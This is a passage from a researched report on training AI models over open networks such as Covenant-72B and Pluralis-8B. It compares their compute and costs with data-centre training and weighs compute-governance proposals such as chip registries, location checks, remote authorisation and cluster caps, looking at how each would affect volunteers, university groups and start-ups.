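The table compares the model's scores before fine-tuning with those of two models trained in conventional data centres and two earlier models that approved participants trained over the internet.

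| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Setting | Open network | Data centre | Data centre | Approved peers | Approved peers |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
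| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% | 57.0% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Consilience did no better, although its score comes from a saved version of an unfinished run. Its developer, Nous Research, later wrote in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run was an initial test and that the company had moved on to training several models in parallel. Covenant-72B is therefore the first model from an internet-wide run to match large data-centre models on a test like this.

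Covenant-72B took a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 70B, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. This doesn't mean the network was more efficient, because its peers trained on newer and better-filtered text, and the last part of training used a special mix that included instructions, code and mathematics. Nobody has trained the same model on the same text in a data centre, so the results can't show how much the compression and the drifting copies reduced quality.

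The organisers fine-tuned the model into a chatbot themselves, outside the network. The chatbot scored 26% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 19% for K2, but only 64% on a set of school-level word problems, against 79% for K2. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

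### Why each peer needed eight B200s

Lidin and colleagues give no reason for the minimum of eight B200s, but memory requirements explain it well. In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each peer trains a full copy of the model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters needs 1,152 gigabytes of memory, not counting activations.

| Eight-chip server | Total HBM | Enough for 1,152 GB? |
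|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | No |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | No, 24 GB short |
| B200 | about 1,440 GB | Yes |

Even the B200 server barely had enough memory on its chips. SparseLoCo's error memory adds 288 gigabytes if it takes four bytes per parameter, which would fill the chips' memory and leave no space for activations. The peers therefore kept the error memory in the server's ordinary memory during training. To compress an update, they moved the error memory onto the chips and moved the optimiser's running averages off.

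The price of joining therefore depends largely on how scarce HBM is. At the HBM4 prices TrendForce expects for 2027, 1,152 gigabytes would cost $28,000–51,000, but peers can't buy the memory without the processors. Renting a B200 server cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026.

The memory each peer needs grows in proportion to the model's size. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the same part of Bittensor where Covenant AI had trained its far smaller one. If each peer had to hold all trillion parameters, it would need 16,000 gigabytes of memory, or 56 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $2.2 million. Adding more peers wouldn't reduce this, because data parallelism speeds up training without dividing the model's memory among the peers.

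### Splitting the model between peers

The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to give each peer a few of the model's layers. A peer receives the intermediate results for a piece of text, runs them through its layers and passes the output to the next peer. Adjustments travel back along the same route.

Pluralis Research, which develops software for training models over open networks, trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026. The model's 8.6 billion parameters were split into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 outside machines, most with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days, and that the model trained on 500 billion tokens.

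The intermediate results are large. A text of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between stages, or 671 megabits in total. Sending them over a 200-megabit connection would take more than three seconds, while a machine in the middle of the pipeline typically needed about 0.3 seconds to do its calculations. The developers built the model so that every layer's contribution could be described by about 51 numbers per token. This made the transfers 100 times smaller without losing information, but it restricted what each layer could learn.

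Machines with the same layers also had to keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued, so each parameter was due for averaging every 400 steps.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of advertised peak chip speed, that was 63% of what a conventional H100 cluster achieves with a model of similar size. An organiser would therefore need chips with about 1.6 times the combined peak speed to match the cluster.

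The model's error stayed slightly above that of a data-centre run on the same text. But the data-centre run covered less than half as many steps and used the same compression. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did.

Training Pluralis-8B also took much less computation, 3.08 × 10²² operations, or about a fifteenth as many as Covenant-72B. At the same speed, its network would have needed about 20 months for a run the size of Covenant-72B's.

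Larger models could make this approach more efficient. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network. However, very large models would need more stages, and each one adds a delay as data travels between machines.

#### How home-grown was the network?

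Many of the contributors' machines were probably rented servers or professional workstations, even when most of the network's graphics cards were consumer models. The median contributor's machine had a 703-megabit connection and 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, several times what a gaming PC has. By late June, gaming cards made up only about 40% of the network, and the most common model was the L40S, a data-centre card.

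Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its machines ran the whole first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the total, and it had another 20 machines in the middle stages. If those were as fast as the ones in the first stage, the company provided more than half of the network's computing power.

An earlier run had wider participation. More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, according to Pluralis.

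#### Orion-100B

The largest model anyone has split across the internet in this way is Orion-100B, with 100 billion parameters. Its developer, Macrocosmos, competes with Covenant AI and also built its system on Bittensor. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, 48 Nvidia A100s in five American data centres trained the model at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, not counting pauses to synchronise.

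Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. By then, the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. At 9,000 tokens a second, matching that total would have taken nearly four years. Orion-100B shows that the software can run a model of this size, but provides almost no evidence of how good the finished model would be.

Cruz criticises the Covenant run because "almost no one can join" at about $50 an hour per peer. Sixteen A100s, enough for one copy of Orion-100B, cost $20 an hour, and one person could contribute a single chip for $1.25. This is a fair point about the price of entry, but Orion's training wasn't cheaper overall:

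| Hardware | Price per hour | Training operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One Covenant peer, eight B200s | $50 | about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| One copy of Orion, 16 A100s | $20 | about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| One H100 in a conventional cluster | $3.92 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The table includes pauses for synchronisation and assumes that the H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed. The prices come from different months in 2026, so small differences mean little. But there is no sign that training over the internet saves money for someone who has to rent the chips, though it could with hardware that would otherwise be idle.

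#### Work that needs less coordination

Some parts of training are easier to spread across many machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that scored best. Generating the attempts only requires running the model, and different machines can do it without communicating with each other.

The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, an improved version of an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. Machines that only generate attempts don't need memory for gradients or optimiser averages, so a compressed 32-billion-parameter model could fit on a volunteer's graphics card. Even so, Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional data centre.

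### Who still controls admission?

| Run | Operations | Minimum hardware | How peers got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | Eight H100s | The organisers approved them |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | Eight B200s | Anyone could register, and a validator chose which updates to use |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 3.1 × 10²² | One approved card with 24 GB | A company-run server admitted them automatically |
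| Orion-100B (2026) | 7 × 10²⁰ | One A100 | The developer chose the machines |

Every machine in Pluralis's run, which the company calls permissionless, had to be admitted by a server called the Authorizer. The server checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, assigned the machine to a stage, and issued it a short-lived pass. Pluralis could change the requirements during the run or remove a machine by not renewing its pass. Avraham and colleagues state that "this run was not decentralized".

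The company admitted at most about 60 outside machines at a time, because new arrivals disrupt a network and additional copies of a stage can diverge. Applicants from 612 internet addresses tried to join. Those from 404 of the addresses never got in, and the rest typically waited about six hours.

In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone without such controls, and the system "fell over almost immediately", Cruz writes, because of overload and deliberate attacks. The company then spent most of a year on much smaller tests. It plans to open Orion to outsiders only after showing that the system works with mixed and interruptible hardware.

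Covenant AI came closest to running an open network, but its peers depended on payments in Bittensor's token. When the company announced it was leaving Bittensor in April 2026, the token's price fell by 15% before partly recovering, according to The Block. A peer that paid for its server in dollars would have earned less for the same work.

Contributors may also have no right to use the model they help to train. Covenant AI published its model under a licence that lets anyone use it, but Pluralis wants a network in which nobody holds all the parameters, so that contributors can share the income from a model that outsiders can't copy. That might give people a better reason to take part, but volunteers would have a claim on revenue and no model to run at home. In the Pluralis-8B run, the company had machines in every stage and saved copies of each stage, so it could have assembled the whole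 model, although individual contributors could not.

### How far behind are open networks?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-wide training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet-wide runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the largest models. If both rates continued, the time to catch up would be:

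years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

For a 1,000-fold gap, this gives five years. Epoch's figure is five and a half, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

The target may be closer than Epoch thought. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³, so those models used at most about 210 times as much compute. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used "considerably less", according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure.

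The word "most" allows for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations possible for Claude Fable 5.0, which would make the gap about 630-fold.

| Starting gap | Catch-up time if open networks grow 20-fold a year | Catch-up time if they grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000-fold | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 630-fold | 4.7 years | 9.3 years |
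| 210-fold | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |

All of these times assume that the largest models keep growing fivefold a year. The result depends more on how fast open networks grow than on the starting gap, and their recent growth looks much slower than 20-fold. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had roughly 16 months earlier, or about fivefold growth a year. At that rate, open networks would never catch up. The notable runs since then, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, were both smaller than Covenant-72B.

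Comparing finished models also understates how far the networks trail large developers, because those developers can train much faster. Epoch AI estimates that a leading data centre can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful training operations a second, so it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Developers can use that speed to test many ideas before they train the model they release.

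Epoch estimated that the Covenant network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than such a data centre. This speed is probably too high, because the whole run would then have taken only six days. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and a run of about 80 days, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

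Equal compute also wouldn't produce an equal model. If Anthropic can train leading models with fewer operations than outsiders had assumed, it must be getting more out of each operation, partly through methods it doesn't publish. Kaplan also notes that models learn to write code and solve science problems during reinforcement learning, a stage that Covenant-72B's training didn't include.

### How large could these networks become?

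Matching the compute of a 2026 Claude model is a more realistic goal for an open network than catching up with the largest models as they grow. At the speed of the Covenant peers, 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 2,900 peers with a total of 23,000 B200s. Those chips would equal only about 2% of the compute that Epoch could not attribute to any named owner at the end of 2025. But renting them would cost about $350 million at $50 an hour per peer, and the efficiency lost by training so many copies of the model could make the cost several times higher.

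To estimate how much computing power people might contribute, Epoch AI looks at two older networks. One is Folding@home, where volunteers' computers simulated proteins, which peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 100 days, a network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 40 times as many as training Covenant-72B took and a fifth of 10²⁶. But Folding@home's computers could work on separate simulations, while computers training a model together have to exchange updates constantly.

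People bought the equipment that runs Bitcoin's network because they expected to earn Bitcoin. Epoch values that equipment at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ operations. This compares only budgets, because Bitcoin machines can't train AI models. A training network would also need an equally attractive way to pay its contributors.

From these cases, Epoch concludes that internet-wide training runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B, which is well within that range. At fivefold growth a year, runs would reach that size in about 2029.

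To catch up with the largest models, an open network would need a training run about 100,000 times the size of Covenant's, which is about 20 times the upper end of Epoch's range. This assumes that the network's runs start 210 times smaller than the largest and grow 20-fold a year, while the largest models keep growing too. Epoch also doubts that open networks will catch up this decade, but expects them to produce larger open-weight models that trail the leaders.

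### What the three operators can do with these networks

The volunteer's RTX 5090 was an accepted card and had enough memory for Pluralis-8B. The computer also needed 80 gigabytes of system memory, which is expensive in late 2026, and a 200-megabit internet connection. With these, the volunteer could have waited for a place and helped train a model that the card could never train alone.

The university group could join neither system. Its eight H200s have 24 gigabytes too little memory for a copy of Covenant-72B, and Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation cards and the L40S. Pluralis had no technical reason to exclude faster chips, so a later run could admit them. The group might also organise a network with other universities. Ten groups with eight H200s each could train a 30-billion-parameter model together, since a full copy needs only 480 gigabytes. Assuming each H200 sustains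 the same speed as an H100, and ignoring losses from the copies drifting apart, training on 600 billion tokens would take about six weeks instead of more than a year on one server. The universities would know each other, so they could do without a crypto token or a system for catching cheats.

The start-up gains most from the training methods, which it can use without an open network. With DiLoCo, it could rent 250 chips from each of four companies and exchange updates between the clusters over the internet, instead of finding 1,000 linked chips at one neocloud. Epoch's figures suggest that training with four copies of the model would take about 30% more compute than training with one. Splitting the run could still be worthwhile if smaller clusters were easier to find or at least 25% cheaper, and it would prevent any single seller from stopping the whole run.

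## What would compute-governance proposals do to independent operators?

Compute governance means regulating AI development through AI chips or information about who has them. Apart from export controls, the rules that were in force or nearly so in late 2026 would mostly mean paperwork for small operators. Some proposals go much further. They would keep small buyers from owning AI chips, or let a chip work only with a government's permission.

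### Why regulators focus on chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, for four reasons. Large clusters are easy to detect because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Whoever holds the chips can prevent others from using them. Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speeds. Finally, only a few companies make advanced chips.

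This concentration makes the other three properties more useful. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so a regulator could record new ones at a handful of factories. If 50 companies in 20 countries made comparable chips, the regulator would need all of them to cooperate. Compute governance therefore relies on the same concentration that leaves small buyers facing high prices and few sellers.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to stop more countries from learning to make advanced chips.

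Governance depends less on concentrated ownership than on concentrated production. If manufacturers and resellers reported every sale, a regulator could follow chips to thousands of universities and small companies, although this would take more work. A government could therefore try to spread ownership while production stayed concentrated, though Barnett wants to keep both concentrated.

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could also "prop up the powerful" and violate civil liberties. Large companies might use a regulator's powers against their competitors. Records of who trains which models would attract spies, and hackers could misuse a mechanism that disables chips. The 19 authors disagree about which of the measures they describe are desirable.

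The proposals include several safeguards. Regulators should exempt consumer hardware and ordinary computing, collect as little private information as possible, and review their thresholds at least once a year. They should restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is so great that later penalties would not be enough. Operators should also be able to challenge decisions in court.

The exemption for consumer hardware would protect the volunteer and exempt nearly all of the world's chips. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But the university group's H200s are data-centre chips, so whether the group is exempt would depend on the minimum size regulators set.

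### Checks on cloud customers

Several proposals would require cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute to verify who their customers are, as banks must. The 2023 US executive order sought such checks for foreign customers, but a new order revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The annual US defence bill would write into law a licence requirement similar to November's rule on large-scale remote use by Chinese companies, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

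Ansari describes a version that collects little information. The cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. It doesn't look at the customer's data or code. Cloud companies already collect most of these records for billing, so Ansari expects such a system to need engineering work but no new research.

The effect on small operators depends on the compute threshold. Running 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, would cost about $270 million at the median H100 rental price of November 2026. Sastry and colleagues concluded that only large companies would reach that threshold.

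The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires the developer of a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, not the cloud company, to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The start-up could reach that threshold after nine and a half months of continuous training, at a cost of about $27 million. The university group would need about a century with its eight H200s.

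Cloud companies could also use software to detect which customers are training AI models. Ansari cites a test in which such software was right 95% of the time. But most of its warnings could still be wrong. Suppose one in 100 jobs is AI training, and the software is 95% accurate on both training jobs and other jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. The customers behind about five in six flagged jobs would then have to explain work that the rule didn't cover.

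Checks would cost small cloud companies more per chip than large ones. If a compliance system cost $2 million a year, a company with a million chips would pay $2 per chip, while one with 2,000 would pay $1,000. That is about 3.5% of the yearly revenue from renting out an H100 at the median reserved price. A start-up that rents from small cloud companies might pay part of this cost through higher rents, or have fewer of them to choose from.

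Who approves customers also matters. Sastry and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the conditions and cloud companies to apply them, because a company that earns money from every customer may approve too many. A start-up whose cloud provider also develops AI models has the opposite worry, that the provider could use a safety check as an excuse to refuse a competitor.

### Registries and limits on sales

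An international chip registry is still an idea. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and auditors could compare the records with the chips an owner has.

The university group would have little to do under such a system. Its reseller would report the purchase, and the group would file a report if it later sold the server. A registry would end the anonymity of buying through a reseller. A government that later wanted to confiscate or restrict chips would know where to find them, though the registry itself would not stop anyone from using a chip.

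A registry that covered only new chips would miss many old ones. At the end of 2025, owners that Epoch AI couldn't name held about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that governments also find existing chips through sales records, inspections, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

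Barnett's proposal would affect the university group far more. He recommends that governments consider "limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers" and steer those buyers towards cloud services. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres that officials can easily monitor. The group could still use AI chips through the cloud but could no longer own them.

That would make the group less independent and raise its costs. If it used eight H200s for 6,000 hours a year, renting them on demand would cost about $222,000 a year, compared with $117,000 to own and run a server. A limit that covered only data-centre chips would not affect the volunteer, but the start-up would no longer have the option of leaving the rental market.

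Governments could also limit how many chips anyone gets. Sastry and colleagues discuss a production quota, which they expect would raise prices and hurt people who already struggle to afford compute. They also discuss a reserve that would buy most new AI chips and release them gradually. In one example, the reserve decides that AI is advancing too quickly and fills only half of every order. A hyperscaler that ordered 400,000 chips would still get 200,000, but a university group that ordered one server couldn't use half a server.

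### Location checks

On 8 December 2026, Mike Rogers, chair of the US House Armed Services Committee, included the Chip Security Act in the text of the annual defence bill. The Act would require location checks on exported chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the bill within days. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

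The version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone somewhere they shouldn't. The department would need to choose only one of several methods, which include regular inspections and location signals.

Inspections would cost small owners more per chip. If an inspector charged $5,000 to visit a university group with eight chips, the visit would add $625 to the cost of each chip. A $50,000 inspection of a data centre with 100,000 chips would add 50 cents per chip.

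Location signals could be much cheaper. In a common design, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It does not show what the chip is computing. The American semiconductor industry's main association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

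The bill is much milder than Barnett's proposal, which would require new chips to prove their location continuously and stop working if they can't. This would make smuggled chips harder to use, but it would also turn the location check into a remote off switch. If the network failed or the authority made a mistake, a lawful owner's chips would stop too.

### Controls inside the chip

Sastry and colleagues describe two types of control that manufacturers could build into AI chips. Both need more research, and both would stay with a chip after its owner sold it.

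One proposal would limit how many chips can work together. A chip could exchange data at full speed with an approved set of others, but only very slowly with chips outside the set. The university group would notice no difference if the approved set had at least eight chips. The start-up would need permission to link its 1,000 chips, and a neocloud might need new permission whenever it rearranged its hardware for another customer.

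Another proposal is remote authorisation, in which the chip would store a digital licence that a regulator had signed and would have to renew. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. In a stricter version, a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it, such as a government, an auditor and an international body. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person.

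Remote authorisation would end the main advantage of owning hardware, because the owner would depend on the regulator much as a customer depends on a cloud company. Sastry and colleagues think such controls might be justified only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high.

Nobody has a working version of these on-chip controls ready to install. One design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and would block further work when it ran out. Each would need at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Protecting the circuits from an owner with physical access to the chip is a much harder problem than finding room for them.

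Ansari cites an estimate that the controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started in late 2026, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. A server that the university group bought in 2026 would be old by then but would still work without a licence.

### A cap on unmonitored hardware

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limits. Under an international agreement led by the United States and China, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also limit training:

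- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a new model.

Nvidia lists a peak 8-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations a second for the B200 and 1,979 trillion for the H100. A server with eight B200s therefore has:

8 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 18.2 H100-equivalents

One such server exceeds the cap by about 14%. The university group would have to move it into a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The group would still own the server but would no longer have independent compute. If the server used H200s instead, it could stay where it was. It would count as only eight H100-equivalents, because the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, though more memory.

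The training limits would be less of a problem for the group. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a new task with 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.5% of the amount that requires approval. If the group trained models from scratch, it would need approval only for runs longer than about five weeks on eight H200s, or 16 days on eight B200s.

The start-up has 62 times as much hardware as the cap allows. It would reach 10²² operations in seven hours and 10²⁴ in 29 days. It could still serve existing models from a monitored data centre, since the agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI.

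Large runs on open training networks would no longer be permissionless, because their organisers would need official approval even if anyone could join. This would have applied to Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which both took more than 10²² operations. The agreement would also rule out new models on the scale of Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. In 2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop AI development. The researchers suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information between governments.

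| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Volunteer with one consumer card | University group with eight AI chips | Start-up with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties above 10²⁵ operations | Law | No effect | No effect | Applies after about nine months of continuous training |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | US order revoked in 2025, but a licence rule covers large-scale Chinese use | No effect | Little or no effect | Possible checks and higher rents |
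| Location checks on exported chips | Bill | No effect | Inspections or signals outside the US | Inspections or signals outside the US |
| Chip registry | Idea | Exempt if it leaves out consumer cards | A report for each purchase or sale | Reports by the owner of the chips |
| Limits on sales to small buyers | Idea | No effect if limited to data-centre chips | Has to rent | May have to rent |
| Limits on chip networking | Idea | No effect | No effect if eight chips may be linked | Needs permission to link its chips |
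| Remote authorisation | Idea | Exempt if it leaves out consumer cards | Needs a renewable licence | Needs a renewable licence |
| Cap of 16 H100-equivalents | Idea | Far below the cap | Eight H200s allowed, eight B200s not | Has to use a monitored facility |

### Why some researchers want lower limits

A cap on each cluster works only if dangerous models require large clusters. Training over the internet weakens this assumption, because many small clusters can contribute to one model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two versions. In the first, one company coordinates several of its own data centres, so a regulator still knows whom to contact. In the second, a community contributes the hardware and no central organisation coordinates the work, so there may be nobody a regulator could order to stop. No network was fully decentralised when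 they wrote, but some developers were aiming for it. The same methods could also help people who want to avoid oversight.

Barnett suggests several responses, one of which is a limit on the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, this would control the size of the model that a cluster could train on its own:

largest model = memory limit ÷ 16 bytes

Barnett gives no figure for the memory limit. If it were 320 gigabytes, an unmonitored cluster could fully train a model with at most 20 billion parameters. But the limit would also stop the university group from serving Kimi K2.5, which takes up 600 gigabytes. The group's eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is over this limit, but only half the speed that Scher and colleagues would allow. For small groups that run models but don't train them, a memory limit is therefore more restrictive than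 a limit on chip speed.

If a memory limit weren't enough, Barnett would consider a lower cap on cluster size, though he recognises that this would be more intrusive. He also mentions asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic. Providers could then monitor the volunteer's home connection even if the graphics card were exempt.

Better algorithms would also push the cap down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. To keep the same assurance, regulators would have to reduce the size of unmonitored clusters at the same rate:

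cap after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3^*t* H100-equivalents

The university group's eight H200s would exceed the cap in less than eight months. The volunteer's RTX 5090, which counts as roughly 0.4 H100-equivalents, would exceed it in a little over three years. Barnett cites estimates of annual progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold. At the highest rate, the RTX 5090 would exceed the cap in less than a year.

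Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor home computers and doubt that anyone could. They would restrict research that makes AI more capable, so that the cap wouldn't have to keep falling. Barnett's version of the plan also restricts research on improving distributed training. Under these rules, the volunteer could keep an unmonitored graphics card partly because companies such as Pluralis and Covenant AI would have to stop improving their methods.

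Other researchers see less need for such measures. Compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute to train leading models, even if they spread the work across many sites (Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). A government could monitor those companies' chip purchases without watching small operators. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make this approach harder, because it requires less communication between chips. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method open networks invent and run it on far more chips.

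The compute figures for open networks support the less restrictive view for now. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took up to about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If only models near the front of the field are dangerous, regulators have no reason yet to restrict small clusters because of open networks.

### The safety case for strict limits

Scher and colleagues start from the possibility that developers will build an AI much more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control it. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people.

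Proponents of compute governance want to intervene during training because a finished model is much harder to contain. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run it. The model's weights are easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. If a dangerous model became public, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

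For small operators, this is a serious argument for early limits. A ban on the largest training runs would leave the university group free to run existing models. If governments waited until someone had released a dangerous model, they might restrict the group's server as well. But the argument holds only if a dangerous model needs a large training run. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised models can achieve impressive results with much less compute. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations. A limit low enough to cover every potentially dangerous specialised model would also restrict a great deal of harmless research.

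Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to governing AI as a separate technology. He regards AI as one use of distributed computing, the worldwide combination of processors, networks, software and data. In his view, governing AI as a whole would therefore require controlling all distributed computing.

Heim and Pilz argue that a government doesn't need to control everything if only a dozen companies can train the most capable models. Data-centre AI chips are a small share of all chips, which supports their argument. It works well for rules like the 2023 American order, which would have left nearly all computing alone.

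Mueller's objection is much stronger against a permanent cap on AI ability than against a threshold that rises with the largest companies' compute use. Sastry and colleagues explain that as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given ability falls, but the compute used for the most capable models has tended to rise. Regulators who worry mainly about the most capable models can therefore raise their threshold over time, and small operators remain exempt. To prevent a particular ability from ever becoming available, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or stop the research that makes lower thresholds necessary. Barnett accepts that compute governance would probably become unworkable if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

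### Do the proposals protect large companies or restrain them?

Rules with high training-compute thresholds mainly restrain large companies, because almost nobody else reaches the thresholds. Barnett notes that AI companies lobby against regulation, and Nvidia opposes remote shutdown. This opposition is some evidence that large companies don't expect to gain from such rules, although a company may oppose a rule even if it would hurt competitors more.

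Choosing a compute threshold that separates large companies from small ones is becoming harder. The 10²⁶ threshold of 2023 would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Europe's 10²⁵ threshold would probably catch more of them, but the start-up could reach it within a year. If developers keep getting more out of each operation, regulators may have to choose between missing some leading models and including many smaller companies. They could also consider what a model can do, or exempt companies with little revenue.

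Rules about who may hold chips favour large companies much more clearly. If small buyers had to use the cloud, as Barnett suggests, hyperscalers would gain customers who could no longer leave by buying their own servers. Keeping chip production concentrated, as Barnett also wants, would protect companies such as Nvidia and TSMC from some future competitors. These drawbacks may be acceptable if the danger is as great as he believes, but independent operators would bear a large part of them.

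The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from training more powerful models, which no current law does. But those companies could presumably keep selling existing models that governments considered safe. A new competitor could use at most 10²⁴ operations to train its own model, while some competing models might have taken nearly 100 times as many. The competitor could reduce this disadvantage by building on open-weight models that were already public.

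Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring their plan requires, but argue that the current path is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. They suggest limiting the monitors' powers by law, making their work transparent and sharing control among several countries. Kryś and colleagues suggest limiting concentrated power in a different way, by letting many people train and own models together. The two approaches conflict most directly over networks like Covenant's, where wider participation means more people to monitor or trust.

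## What can public compute and competition policy change?

Public compute programmes offer universities and small companies free or cheap time on AI chips. Current programmes provide a tiny share of the world's AI compute, and their users need approval from a public body. Competition policy can help customers switch cloud providers and can punish suppliers that fix prices, but it can't create another chipmaker like TSMC.

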